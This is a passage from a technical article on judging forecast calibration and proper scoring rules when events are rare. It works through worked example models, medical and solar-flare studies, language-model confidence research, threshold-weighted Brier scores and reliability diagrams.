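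Platt scaling avoids the need to know β because it estimates the conversion from outcomes in data with the original class mix. But the usual version assumes that the logarithm of the real odds is a linear function of the classifier's output, which is wrong if that output is already a probability. With β = 1/99, balanced-data forecasts of 10%, 90% and 99% should become 0.11%, 8.3% and 50%. A Platt curve that is right for the first two converts the third to 13%, so the largest error falls on the cases most likely to be events. Fitting the curve to the logarithm of the classifier's odds solves this problem, because the conversion then only has to subtract a constant, log 99.

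### Patients with rare conditions

Class-by-class measures have also led to claims of miscalibration in hospital models. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. They focused mainly on selective prediction, where a model refers the cases it is least certain about to a doctor. They measured calibration by the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, first for all patients and then separately for patients with and without each condition.

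The overall gap was about 2 percentage points for the researchers' main model, which combines both kinds of data. They call this figure deceptively low and report severe miscalibration within the classes, especially for underrepresented conditions.

A perfectly calibrated model can produce the same contrast. Model D gives 90 of the events a forecast of 9%, so it is 91% confident that each is not an event. It is wrong every time because the analyst has selected only events. The gap is 92 points for events and less than one point for non-events. The hospital models may well be miscalibrated for rare conditions, but showing this would require grouping patients by forecast.

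Lechuga López and colleagues also blame the class-dependent gap for the fact that selective prediction often made the models look worse. Their main model had an AUC of 0.739 on all patients but a selective AUC, which summarizes performance as the model refers more or fewer cases to a doctor, of 0.705. This can happen without miscalibration too. Model D's AUC is 0.90. If it refers its 1,000 most uncertain cases, all those with a forecast of 9%, the remaining 9,000 have identical forecasts and the AUC drops to 0.5. The referral is still a good one, because those 1,000 cases include 90 of the 100 events.

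They also gave more weight to patients with uncommon conditions during training. The selective AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.764 and the ordinary AUC hardly changed (0.739 to 0.742), but the overall calibration gap more than doubled, from 2.08 to 4.88 points. These results fit the expectation that extra weight on events inflates their probabilities without adding much information. An analyst who looked only at the gap among patients with the condition could easily have mistaken the inflation for better calibration.

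### Language models that are usually right

In some recent language-model research, the rare class is the model's own mistakes. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to divide long answers into claims and state its confidence in each. In one version, the training reward for each claim was 1 if the claim was correct, plus 1 minus the squared error of the stated confidence, minus a fixed amount. About 95% of the confidences were above 0.9 after training, whether or not the claims were correct.

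Liu and Wang's first explanation is that correct claims came to outnumber incorrect ones during training, which biased the Brier term toward uniformly high confidence. High average confidence is right when most claims are correct, but the Brier score does not reward an average above the share of correct claims. About 84% of this model's claims were correct. If it could not tell which ones, its best option would be 84% confidence in every claim, which would score 0.135. The model's actual score was 0.192, worse than the 0.161 it would have scored by claiming certainty every time, assuming the two published figures cover the same claims. Training had therefore not produced the forecasts that the score rewards.

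Their second explanation fits better. The training method compares whole answers, and answers differ mostly in how many of their claims are correct. The reward makes this worse. If a claim has a probability q of being correct and the model states q as its confidence, the expected reward before the fixed penalty is 1 + q². Overstating an 84% claim as 95% loses only 0.012, while replacing it with a claim that is 94% likely to be correct gains 0.178, about fifteen times as much. Under a strictly proper score, honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for a given claim, but here the model also chose which claims to make.

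Liu and Wang tried to fix the imbalance by weighting the squared errors. They weighted each correct claim by (1 − β) / (1 − β^m), where m is the number of correct claims in a training batch and β is 0.999, and they weighted incorrect claims by the same formula with their own count. In a batch with 840 correct and 160 incorrect claims, each incorrect claim would count 3.8 times as much as a correct one. A model that fully optimized this score would then be badly underconfident, giving 58% confidence to a claim that is 84% likely to be correct.

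The weights made little difference. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.154 to 0.143, the Brier score fell from 0.192 to 0.188, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.621. Since the original model was overconfident, lowering its confidence may have helped a little, but the size of the correction depended on the class counts rather than on how overconfident the model was.

Their final method trained confidence separately, using pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidences, so the choice of claims did not affect the comparison. The AUC rose to 0.667 after a further stage of training for accuracy. The Brier score was 0.195, no better than before. Liu and Wang emphasize the AUC more because the other two measures can reward a model that always predicts the average accuracy. However, the AUC cannot detect overconfidence because it depends only on the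 order of the forecasts. A model that compressed all its confidences into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 without changing their order would have the same AUC.

In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) found that language models adapted to text classification were more accurate than logistic regression but remained markedly overconfident. The Brier score and the average calibration gap sometimes made the language models look better calibrated than logistic regression, because correct predictions dominated the averages and masked the confident mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues therefore propose a "Balanced Brier Score", which balances correct and incorrect predictions among those with similar confidence. Mosquera and colleagues used almost the same name for a different score, which balances events and non-events.

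A model that makes 100 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 95 right is perfectly calibrated, and its plain Brier score is 0.0475. The simplest way to balance correct and incorrect predictions is to average the squared error of the correct ones, 0.0025, with that of the incorrect ones, 0.9025, which gives 0.4525. A model that made the same predictions with 50% confidence would get a better score, 0.25, although it is right 95% of the time. With equal weights, 50% confidence gives the best score for any group that contains both correct and incorrect predictions, whatever share is correct. Gentler weights would distort less, but giving mistakes any more weight than their share of the predictions makes the best stated confidence lower than the true accuracy.

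A poor balanced score is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, even for a model that is overconfident. Fonseca and colleagues' calibration curves are better evidence because they compare confidence with accuracy directly. The researchers report that these curves are consistent with the new score.

Their complaint about the plain Brier score applies to rare events generally, including the mistakes of a very accurate classifier. Suppose a language model's confidence is always 99.9% but it is right 97% of the time, while a logistic regression's confidence is always 82% and it is right 85% of the time. The language model makes thirty times as many mistakes as its confidence implies. Yet its miscalibration adds 0.0008 to its Brier score, slightly less than the 0.0009 added for the logistic regression. The logarithmic score penalizes the language model's miscalibration much more heavily without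 any class weights, adding 0.073 compared with 0.003 for the logistic regression.

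## Can a proper score rank the less useful model first?

A proper score can rank the less useful model first. Stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score, but this doesn't determine which of two models ranks higher when both are wrong or when they have different information. The Brier score in effect ranks such models by how useful they are on average to hypothetical users whose decision thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. People who look for rare events mostly act at low thresholds, so the model with the better Brier score can be worse for them.

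### The cost of acting at a threshold

Suppose a user acts on every case whose forecast is above a threshold t, for example by checking a payment or ordering a biopsy. Let each false alarm have a loss of t and each missed event a loss of 1 − t. Only their ratio matters. At a threshold of 2%, the loss from a missed event is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 times the loss from a false alarm.

With these losses, t is the right threshold for acting. If the true probability is q, acting has an expected loss of t(1 − q) and doing nothing has an expected loss of (1 − t)q. The first minus the second is t − q, so acting has the lower expected loss exactly when q is above t.

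The Brier score is twice the average of this cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To check this, take a single case with forecast p:

- If y = 0, the user raises a false alarm at every threshold below p, and each costs t. Adding up t from 0 to p gives p²/2.
- If y = 1, the user misses the event at every threshold from p upward, and each miss costs 1 − t. Adding up 1 − t from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2.

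Doubling these gives p² and (1 − p)², which are the squared errors. Subject to technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these threshold costs, and the scores differ only in the weights. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to work published in 1966 and 1989.

### Models B and D at a threshold of 2%

Model D flags 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in the running example, which gives 910 false alarms and 10 missed events. At a threshold of 2%, its total loss is 910 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.98 = 28. Model B has 40 false alarms and 40 missed events, so its loss is 40 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.98 = 40. D has the lower loss, yet B has the better Brier score, 0.0080 against 0.0092.

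| Threshold | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 40 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 2% | 98 | 40 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| 5% | 95 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 190 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 460 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 730 |

B makes the same decisions at every threshold, and because it has as many false alarms as misses, its cost is always 40. D's cost is 10 + 900t for thresholds between 0.11% and 9%, which reaches 40 at about 3.3%. Below 0.11%, D flags everyone and its cost is at most 11. D therefore has a lower cost than B at every threshold below about 3.3%.

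D is also better at thresholds above 60%, where it flags nobody while B still flags its 100 cases, of which only 60% are events. B's lower Brier score comes entirely from thresholds between 3.3% and 60%, which favor B by 0.0029. Thresholds above 60% favor D by 0.0016. Those below 3.3% favor D by only 0.0001, so the range that includes a user who acts at 2% hardly affects the result.

The Brier score weights all decision thresholds evenly, so half the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm does more harm than a missed event. Few people who screen for fraud or cancer consider a false alarm worse than a missed case. Thresholds below 10% together get a tenth of the weight.

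Miscalibration does not cause the problem. Model C is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score of the five, but at a 2% threshold it flags the same cases as B and costs the same 40. Model E has the worst Brier score but costs as little as D because it flags the same 1,000 cases. E's 100% forecasts would badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities, and at a 20% threshold E costs more than twice as much as flagging nobody. A low cost at one threshold is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are right.

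### When two proper scores disagree

The logarithmic score is the same kind of sum, but its weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 51 at a threshold of 2% and 4 at 50%. The Brier score's weight is 2 at every threshold. The logarithmic score reverses the order of B and D. D scores 0.038, while B scores infinity because 40 events happened that B had given a probability of 0.

The reversal would remain without the infinite penalty. If B predicted 99.9% and 0.1% instead of 100% and 0%, its logarithmic score would be 0.056, much worse than D's, and its Brier score would still be about 0.0080.

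The two scores can disagree because they average the same losses across decision thresholds with different weights. A forecaster who knows the true probability makes the decision with the lowest expected loss at every threshold, so no choice of weights can rank another forecaster higher. When each of two imperfect models has the lower expected loss at some thresholds, their ranking depends on the weights.

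Calibrated models with different information can also rank differently depending on the score or threshold. Ehm and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Holzmann and Eulert that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does, the better-informed one wins under every proper score. C and D therefore both beat Model A, which uses only the base rate. But C and D group the cases differently, and neither has all the other's information. C wins on the Brier score and on the logarithmic score (0.033 against 0.038), while D has the lower expected loss at a 2% threshold. Switching to the logarithmic score gives low thresholds more weight, but doesn't guarantee that the model best suited to them wins.

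Real forecasts show the same disagreement. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017, when flares of the chosen strength occurred on about 30% of occasions. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but a worse logarithmic score (infinite against 0.587). The Dublin forecast led to lower loss at decision thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean one led to lower loss above 50%. The Korean forecast was also much better calibrated, with a calibration component of 0.007 against 0.034, but it separated flare days from quiet days less well. A satellite operator who wanted a warning at a risk of 10% would have done better with the less calibrated forecast.

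### The medical case against the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) made the best-known criticism of this kind in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They simulated a disease with a prevalence of 20% that is fatal if missed and easy to treat if found, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, which a surgeon can remove with little harm. They compared two yes-or-no tests, four versions of a risk model, and the policies of treating everyone and treating nobody.

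They judged usefulness by net benefit, the share of patients a test correctly flags minus t/(1 − t) times the share it wrongly flags. On the same data, net benefit at threshold t equals π − cost/(1 − t), where cost is the average cost per patient, so net benefit and average cost always give the same ranking. The table shows their results at a 5% threshold. Lower Brier scores and higher net benefits are better.

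| Test, model or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test (finds 95% of cases, clears 50% of healthy patients) | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| Specific test (finds 50% of cases, clears 95% of healthy patients) | 0.140 | 0.098 |
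| Model that severely underestimates risk | 0.176 | 0.092 |
| Treat nobody | 0.200 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks the specific test far ahead of the sensitive one, although the specific test misses half the patients with a fatal disease. It also ranks the model that underestimates risk ahead of the one that overestimates it, and ranks treating everyone last. The Brier score can also favor the more sensitive test when the more specific one is more useful. At a prevalence of 70%, with a treatment so harmful that doctors should act only when the risk is above 80%, the test that found more cases had the better Brier score (0.109 against 0.121), but the test that raised fewer false alarms had the higher net benefit (0.44 against 0.39).

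Part of the gap between the two tests comes from how Assel and colleagues scored them. They counted a positive result as a forecast of 100%, but only 32% of patients with a positive result on the sensitive test have the disease. When they instead used the disease frequency after each result as the forecast, the gap narrowed, but the specific test still scored better, with 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test. Yet a patient with a negative result on the specific test still has a 12% risk of disease, so someone who treats any patient with a risk above 5% would make the same decision whatever the result.

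Assel and colleagues conclude that the Brier score should not be used to decide whether doctors use a test or which of two tests they use. They accept it as a general measure of forecasts and have used it in the early stages of building models. They also point out that the calibrated model had the best Brier score and the best net benefit of the four models, as propriety requires.

Net benefit gave the sensible ranking in every scenario because each scenario assumed a threshold, which net benefit takes as an input. Assel and colleagues describe clinical judgment as "hardwired" into the measure. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, conclude that the simulation results follow from the Brier score's even weighting over thresholds, so changing the weights can fix the problem without giving up proper scores.

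Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, raises a different objection, that net benefit has no fixed value marking a useless model. She prefers to divide a model's cost by the cost of the best policy that ignores the model, so that 1 means the model adds nothing. In the running example, at a threshold of 2%, the best such policy is to flag nobody, which costs 98, so model D scores 0.29 and model B scores 0.41. At a threshold of 20%, D scores 1 because it also flags nobody.

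### Scores that weight thresholds

An analyst can give more weight to the thresholds that matter and keep the score proper. At every threshold, forecasting the true probability leads to the decision with the lowest expected loss, so it also gives the lowest expected loss under any weighted average of thresholds. If the weights are positive at practically every threshold, the score is also strictly proper. Weighting outcomes instead moves the break-even point, and an earlier section showed that it rewards inflated probabilities.

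The simplest version counts only the thresholds between two limits, a and b, and weights them equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, found a quick way to calculate it:

1. Raise every forecast below a to a, and lower every forecast above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score of these clipped forecasts.
3. Subtract the Brier score that perfect forecasts would get after the same clipping.
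4. Divide by 2(b − a) to get the average cost per case.

Their main formula omits the 2, which their proof includes, but a constant does not affect rankings.

With limits of 1% and 3% in the running example, D's forecasts of 9% and 0.11% become 3% and 1%. B's forecasts of 100% and 0 also become 3% and 1%, but for different cases. The squared errors add up to 96.20 for D, 96.68 for B and 95.08 for perfect forecasts. Subtracting the total for perfect forecasts leaves 1.12 for D and 1.60 for B, and dividing by 0.04 gives total costs of 28 and 40. These match the costs at 2% because 2% is the middle of the range and both costs vary linearly within it.

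Flores and colleagues prove that this bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. It does not distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the range, so Model E, which forecasts 100%, ties with the calibrated Model D. The score measures how well the forecasts serve a group of users, but it is a poor test of calibration outside the range.

A reply to Assel and colleagues repeated the simulation with a million patients and averaged the score over thresholds from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now had the best score (0.12), followed by the specific test (0.18), treating everyone (0.20) and treating nobody (0.35). The results for the four risk models are harder to trust. The model labeled as calibrated had a worse plain Brier score than the one that underestimates risk (0.17 against 0.15), which should not happen in so large a sample if the first model states the true probabilities.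 The original net benefit figures are a better guide. At thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, the calibrated model ranked first and the overestimating model ranked ahead of the underestimating one, so a bounded score would probably rank them the same way.

Flores and colleagues also tried the bounded score on real data to choose a model for deciding which women should take tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer. Experts have proposed acting at risks of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Three ordinary models had a plain Brier score of 0.0263, and a fourth, trained with an internal decision threshold of 2%, had a much worse 0.0415. Between 1.66% and 3%, the fourth model had the better bounded score, 0.000545 against 0.000662 for each of the others.

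That reversal is less impressive than it seems. The size of these figures suggests they leave out the division in step 4. On that scale, giving the drug to every woman would score at most 0.000624, which also beats the three ordinary models. On average, a calibrated model does no worse than a policy that ignores it, so the ordinary models were probably miscalibrated at low risks, and part of the fourth model's lead may come from their miscalibration. The fourth model's probabilities may be useful for this decision, but its plain score is a reason not to quote them to patients.

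Few machine-learning researchers use proper scores to evaluate classifiers. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the measures they reported. More than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at ICML, a general conference, and FAccT, a fairness conference, reported accuracy. Papers at CHIL, a health conference, favored AUC, which measures only discrimination. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15%. Accuracy is 1 minus twice the average loss at a threshold of 50%, so it suits only users who consider a false alarm as bad as a missed event.

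Zhu and colleagues use smooth weights instead of hard limits. Their weighted Brier score averages the loss over all thresholds, with weights that follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can peak anywhere. The plain score corresponds to a flat curve. In one simulation, they took a model that gives the true probabilities and made two overconfident copies. One exaggerated only the forecasts of 50% or more, turning 80% into 92%, for example. The other exaggerated only those below 50%, turning 30% into 14%. Both copies had the same plain score (0.1068 on their halved scale). With weights concentrated at low thresholds, the second copy scored worse, at 0.1227 against 0.1077 for the first, because someone who acts at 20% would act on either 80% or 92% but would wrongly dismiss a 30% risk forecast as 14%.

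Their medical example concerns men with slow-growing prostate cancer whose doctors monitor it with repeated biopsies. A risk model could let some men skip the next biopsy. Zhu and colleagues assumed that missing a cancer that has progressed is about seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which makes the threshold 1/8, and chose two weight curves that peak there. They used 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 men and compared two models:

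- The first learned from the real biopsy results.
- The second learned from results with simulated errors but also had an extra, simulated predictor.

The second model discriminated better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.76, but men had only 73% as many high-grade cancers as it predicted. The first model had a slightly better plain score, 0.076 against 0.078, though the difference could have been due to chance. Its weighted scores were clearly better, at 0.088 against 0.096 with one curve and 0.084 against 0.095 with the other.

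The weights did not change which model ranked first here, but they strengthened the evidence because the second model's errors were mostly at low risks, where they would send men for unnecessary biopsies. Zhu and colleagues created the dilemma by adding errors and a predictor, so the example shows how the score behaves but not how often it would change a hospital's choice.

### Plotting the cost at every threshold

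An analyst who does not want to choose weights can plot the cost at every threshold. In *Brier Curves*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) plot twice the average cost against the threshold, so that the area under the curve is the Brier score. Ehm and colleagues call a similar plot a Murphy diagram and extend it to forecasts of quantities such as wind speed.

If one model's cost curve is never above another's and is lower somewhere, the first model is at least as good under every proper score and for every user who acts on the forecasts. Checking this takes a finite number of comparisons, because between two neighboring forecast values the set of flagged cases stays the same and the cost is a straight line. It is therefore enough to compare the two models at the ends of each stretch.

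In the running example, C is never worse than B or A, and D is never worse than E or A. That leaves C and D, whose curves cross at about 3.3%. D is better for users with thresholds below that and C for users above it, and D has no benefit for anyone above 9%. Among the solar flare forecasts, the one from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean one at every threshold, so no choice of weights could have reversed their order.

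Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two small classifiers with almost equal Brier scores, 0.244 and 0.240, whose curves cross several times. They suggest building a hybrid that uses whichever model has the lower loss at the user's threshold. But if an analyst uses the same data to choose the model at each threshold and to evaluate the hybrid, the hybrid will look better than it is, because some of the wins will be luck. Crossings in a small sample may also be luck, so Ehm and colleagues plot the difference between two curves with a confidence band.

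The curve also helps locate miscalibration. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues draw a second curve below it, showing the loss if the user could pick the best cutoff for each threshold, regardless of the stated probabilities. For a simple classifier trained on congressional voting records, the gap between the curves was concentrated at thresholds below 50%, even though the classifier ranked the cases well. Recalibration narrowed most of the gap, but not the part between 20% and 40%.

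The class-averaged Brier score is also provably an area under a cost curve, but that curve assumes users choose cutoffs without accounting for the base rate. When 1% of cases are events, a user who should act on probabilities above 1% is assumed to act only above 50%. Inflated probabilities score well because they compensate for this overly high cutoff.

### Who chooses the weights?

All these repairs require someone to know, at least roughly, what errors cost. The range of costs they choose can determine which model wins. With a range of 1% to 5%, Model D's average cost is 37 and B's is 40, so D wins. With a range of 1% to 6%, D's average is 41.5 and B wins. A developer who prefers one model could choose a range that favors it, so the range should be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

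Assel and colleagues reply that little information is needed and that decisions require it anyway. A doctor cannot use a model of infection risk without some view of how much worse an untreated infection is than unnecessary antibiotics. This is convincing for a hospital with one decision in mind, but less so for a public forecast of rain or earthquakes, whose users have many different thresholds that the forecaster does not know.

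Zhu and colleagues suggest showing doctors a series of patients with their estimated risks, asking whom they would treat, and building the weight curve from the answers. They found that the exact curve mattered little as long as it fitted the clinical problem. Flores and colleagues object that doctors can't easily say how spread out a Beta distribution should be, and that a lower and an upper limit on the threshold are easier to justify. With limits, however, a threshold just outside the range gets no weight. A curve also suits a population whose members weigh the harms differently, such as one where younger patients would accept surgery at a risk of 10% and older ones would wait for 20%.

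The plain Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, so an analyst who reports it is still choosing weights. For a rare and dangerous disease, that choice gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 2%.

Threshold costs also assume that the user can act on every case above the threshold. Flores and colleagues recommend other measures when a fixed budget limits how many cases the user can act on. If a bank can check only 100 payments, it needs the model with the most frauds among its 100 highest forecasts, whatever the threshold. Model B's 100 flagged cases include 60 events. Model D gives 1,000 cases the same forecast of 9%, so 100 of them picked at random would include about nine.

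## How should calibration be judged when events are rare?

An analyst should compare forecasts with observed frequencies among cases with similar forecasts, and then measure how much recalibrating the forecasts on separate data improves a proper score. Both steps are harder when events are rare, because most forecasts lie close to 0 and a handful of events can determine the result.

### Group cases by forecast

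A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against the forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, those that are too high lie below it, and those that are too low lie above it. Model B has only two points. The event happened 60% of the time when the forecast was 100%, and 0.4% of the time when the forecast was 0%.

Some researchers still draw these diagrams separately for events and non-events. *EVEREST* (2026), which describes a neural network for forecasting rare events, does this for strong solar flares. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 0.0097 for 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 for 104 periods with one. The paper attributes the second figure to the small number of flares in each bin. But, as in the hospital study, selecting only events makes every forecast below 100% count as an error. Under the usual calculation, a gap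 of 0.4236 means that the average forecast for the flares was about 58%, which would be impressive discrimination for an event that occurs in 0.14% of periods.

### Choose the bins

The diagram needs bins unless a model has only a few distinct forecasts. A common choice is ten bins of equal width, 0 to 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on. When events are rare, almost every case falls into the first bin. Both of Model D's forecasts fall there, so the diagram shows a single point with an average forecast of 1% and an observed frequency of 1%.

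Suppose a developer compresses D's forecasts, changing 9% to 5% and 0.11% to 0.56%. The average forecast is still 1%, so the diagram doesn't change. But the forecast is now just over half the event rate in the high-risk group and about five times the event rate in the low-risk group.

Lane advises placing each bin's point at the average forecast in the bin, because the middle can mislead if the forecasts are unevenly spread. The middle of the first bin is 5%, so a point placed there would make the calibrated Model D seem to overstate the risk by a factor of five.

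Bins with equal numbers of cases work better. Ten bins of 1,000 cases put D's high-risk group in its own bin and expose the compressed forecasts. But bins of this size are too coarse for Model B. If the software splits tied forecasts, B's top bin contains its 100 flagged cases and 900 others, with an average forecast of 10% and an observed frequency of about 6.4%. The error of 40 percentage points among the flagged cases then appears as less than 4. The highest forecasts therefore need smaller bins, and a model with only a few distinct forecasts needs one bin for each. A magnified or logarithmic scale near 0 also helps, since 0.1% and 1% are almost indistinguishable on an ordinary axis.

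In earlier work, Dimitriadis and colleagues showed how much the choice of bins can matter. Their reliability diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. One version had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%, which came from a bin with very few cases. Their later paper quotes a 2022 review's warning that the choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results", intentionally or not.

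### Show how uncertain each bin is

Each bin needs a confidence interval, whose relative width depends more on the number of events than on the number of cases. D's high-risk group has 90 events in 1,000 cases, so a 95% interval for its true frequency runs from about 7% to 11%. The low-risk group has nine times as many cases but only 10 events, and its interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.20%. Its true risk could therefore plausibly be half or nearly twice the forecast of 0.11%.

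Smaller bins are even less informative. If 1,000 cases have a true risk of 0.11%, there is a 33% chance of no events and a 97% chance of three or fewer, so an observed frequency anywhere from 0 to 0.3% is compatible with a perfect forecast. Error bars based on the ordinary standard error, as in one of Lane's diagrams, have zero length when a bin has no events, which makes the least informative bins look the most certain. A better rule of thumb is that zero events in n cases is consistent with a true frequency of up to about 3/n.

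Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish confidence bands, drawn around the observed curve to show where the true frequencies may lie, from consistency bands, drawn around the diagonal to show how far the curve would stray by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. Consistency bands show more directly whether a departure from the diagonal could be due to chance. Both kinds rely on the cases being independent, which is doubtful for consecutive days of weather or repeated tests on one patient.

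A wide band means that the data could not have detected an error of that size, not that the model is calibrated. The analyst can widen the bin or collect more events. This caution doesn't apply to Model B's top forecasts, because a forecast of 100% is wrong if even one flagged case is not an event.

### Check the average and the slope

We can check calibration with two numbers that are calculated from all the events at once, without bins. The simpler one compares the average forecast with the base rate. Here the base rate is 1%, based on 100 events. There could easily have been 80 or 120 events by chance, so an average forecast is clearly wrong only if it is outside about 0.8% to 1.2%.

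The other number is the calibration slope. The analyst fits the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Calibrated forecasts have a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means that the forecasts are too spread out, as they are for an overconfident model, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. Ferrer and Ramos use essentially this equation to correct forecasts, and its slope also serves as a diagnosis.

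| Forecasts | Average forecast | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| B: 100% or 0 | 1% | 0.43* |
| D: 9% or 0.11% | 1% | 1 |
| D compressed: 5% or 0.56% | 1% | 2.0 |
| D after balanced training: 91% or 10% | 18% | 1 |
| E: 100% or 0 | 10% | 0.32* |

*Calculated with 99.9% and 0.1%, because 100% and 0 have infinite log-odds.

The checks catch different errors. Model B and the compressed version of D pass the check on the average forecast because their errors in the two groups cancel out. Balanced training multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it leaves the slope at 1 but raises the average forecast to 18 times the base rate.

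The slope is less informative for crisp forecasts, because it depends on the values that replace 0 and 100%. Using 1% and 99% would give B a slope of 0.64 instead of 0.43. Both are well below 1, but neither measures how overconfident B is. A single slope can also miss a curve that is too high in one range and too low in another, so these checks can only supplement the reliability diagram.

### Measure what recalibration gains

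Neither check gives the size of the error on the scale of a proper score. Ferrer and Ramos propose a measure that does, which they call calibration loss:

1. Calculate a proper score for the original forecasts.
2. Use separate data to fit a conversion from forecasts to corrected probabilities.
3. Calculate the score of the corrected forecasts.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

The share of a model's Brier score that recalibration can remove is the drop in score divided by the original score. Recalibrating Model B turns it into Model C and lowers the score from 0.0080 to 0.0064, so miscalibration made up 20% of B's score. Recalibrating Model E turns it into Model D and lowers the score from 0.0920 to 0.0092, so miscalibration made up 90% of E's score.

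The choice of score matters for small probabilities. For the compressed version of D, recalibration removes only 1.9% of the Brier score but 9% of the logarithmic score. Ferrer and Ramos recommend the logarithmic score as the default, partly for this reason.

The data for step 2 must be separate because a flexible conversion can fit random noise in a sample. Ferrer and Ramos showed this with 400 simulated cases, 20% of them in the smaller class, by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. When they fitted and tested this conversion on the same cases, perfectly calibrated forecasts appeared miscalibrated. When they tested it on separate cases, it made the calibrated forecasts worse, so the calibration loss was negative. The equation above gave the right diagnosis either way because its two parameters can't fit much noise.

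If data are scarce, an analyst can use cross-validation, which divides the cases into parts and corrects the probabilities in each part with a conversion fitted on the others. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) did this with a two-parameter conversion for seven language models. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without special training and by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three with it. The models' ability to rank the cases hardly changed, so badly scaled probabilities caused most of the first four models' disadvantage.

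Calibration loss can still be too low if the conversion is poorly suited to the error. For example, temperature scaling fits only a slope, so it can't repair the uniform inflation from balanced training. In Ferrer and Ramos's simulations, it understated how serious such errors were. An analyst should try more than one conversion and compare them on data not used to fit any of them.

### Let the data choose the bins

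Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to draw the reliability diagram and to split the score. The only assumption is that the chance of the event never falls as the forecast rises. The method sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case as its own group, with an event rate of 0 or 1. Whenever a group has a higher event rate than the next one, the method merges the two and gives them their pooled rate.

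Suppose six cases, sorted from lowest to highest forecast, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so those two cases merge and get their average, 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth outcome, 0, so all three merge at 1/3. The corrected forecasts are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, and the remaining groups are the bins.

The score then splits into Murphy's three parts, here called miscalibration (his reliability), discrimination (his resolution) and uncertainty. The calculation follows Siegert's method of comparing scores and uses the isotonic forecasts as the corrected forecasts. For every proper score, miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty equals the score exactly, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. For Model B, the three parts equal Murphy's because B has only two forecast values and the higher one has the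 higher event rate.

The method separates fixable errors from lasting ones in the day-ahead solar-flare forecasts from the previous section. All four forecasts in the table have an uncertainty of 0.211.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Belgian | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
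| Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The Dublin forecast has the worst score, but nearly 18% of that score is miscalibration, because the forecast overstated the risk. After correction, it scores much better than the Korean forecast, which correction would improve only a little.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also studied stronger flares, which occurred on only 3.5% of 431 days. Of 17 forecasts, the one from NICT, a Japanese research institute, had the best Brier score by a wide margin. Like Model B, it consisted entirely of zeros and ones, and its logarithmic score was infinite. It also led to the lowest loss at most decision thresholds, so its advantage was not limited to the Brier score. But there were only about 15 flare days, too few to be confident about the ranking.

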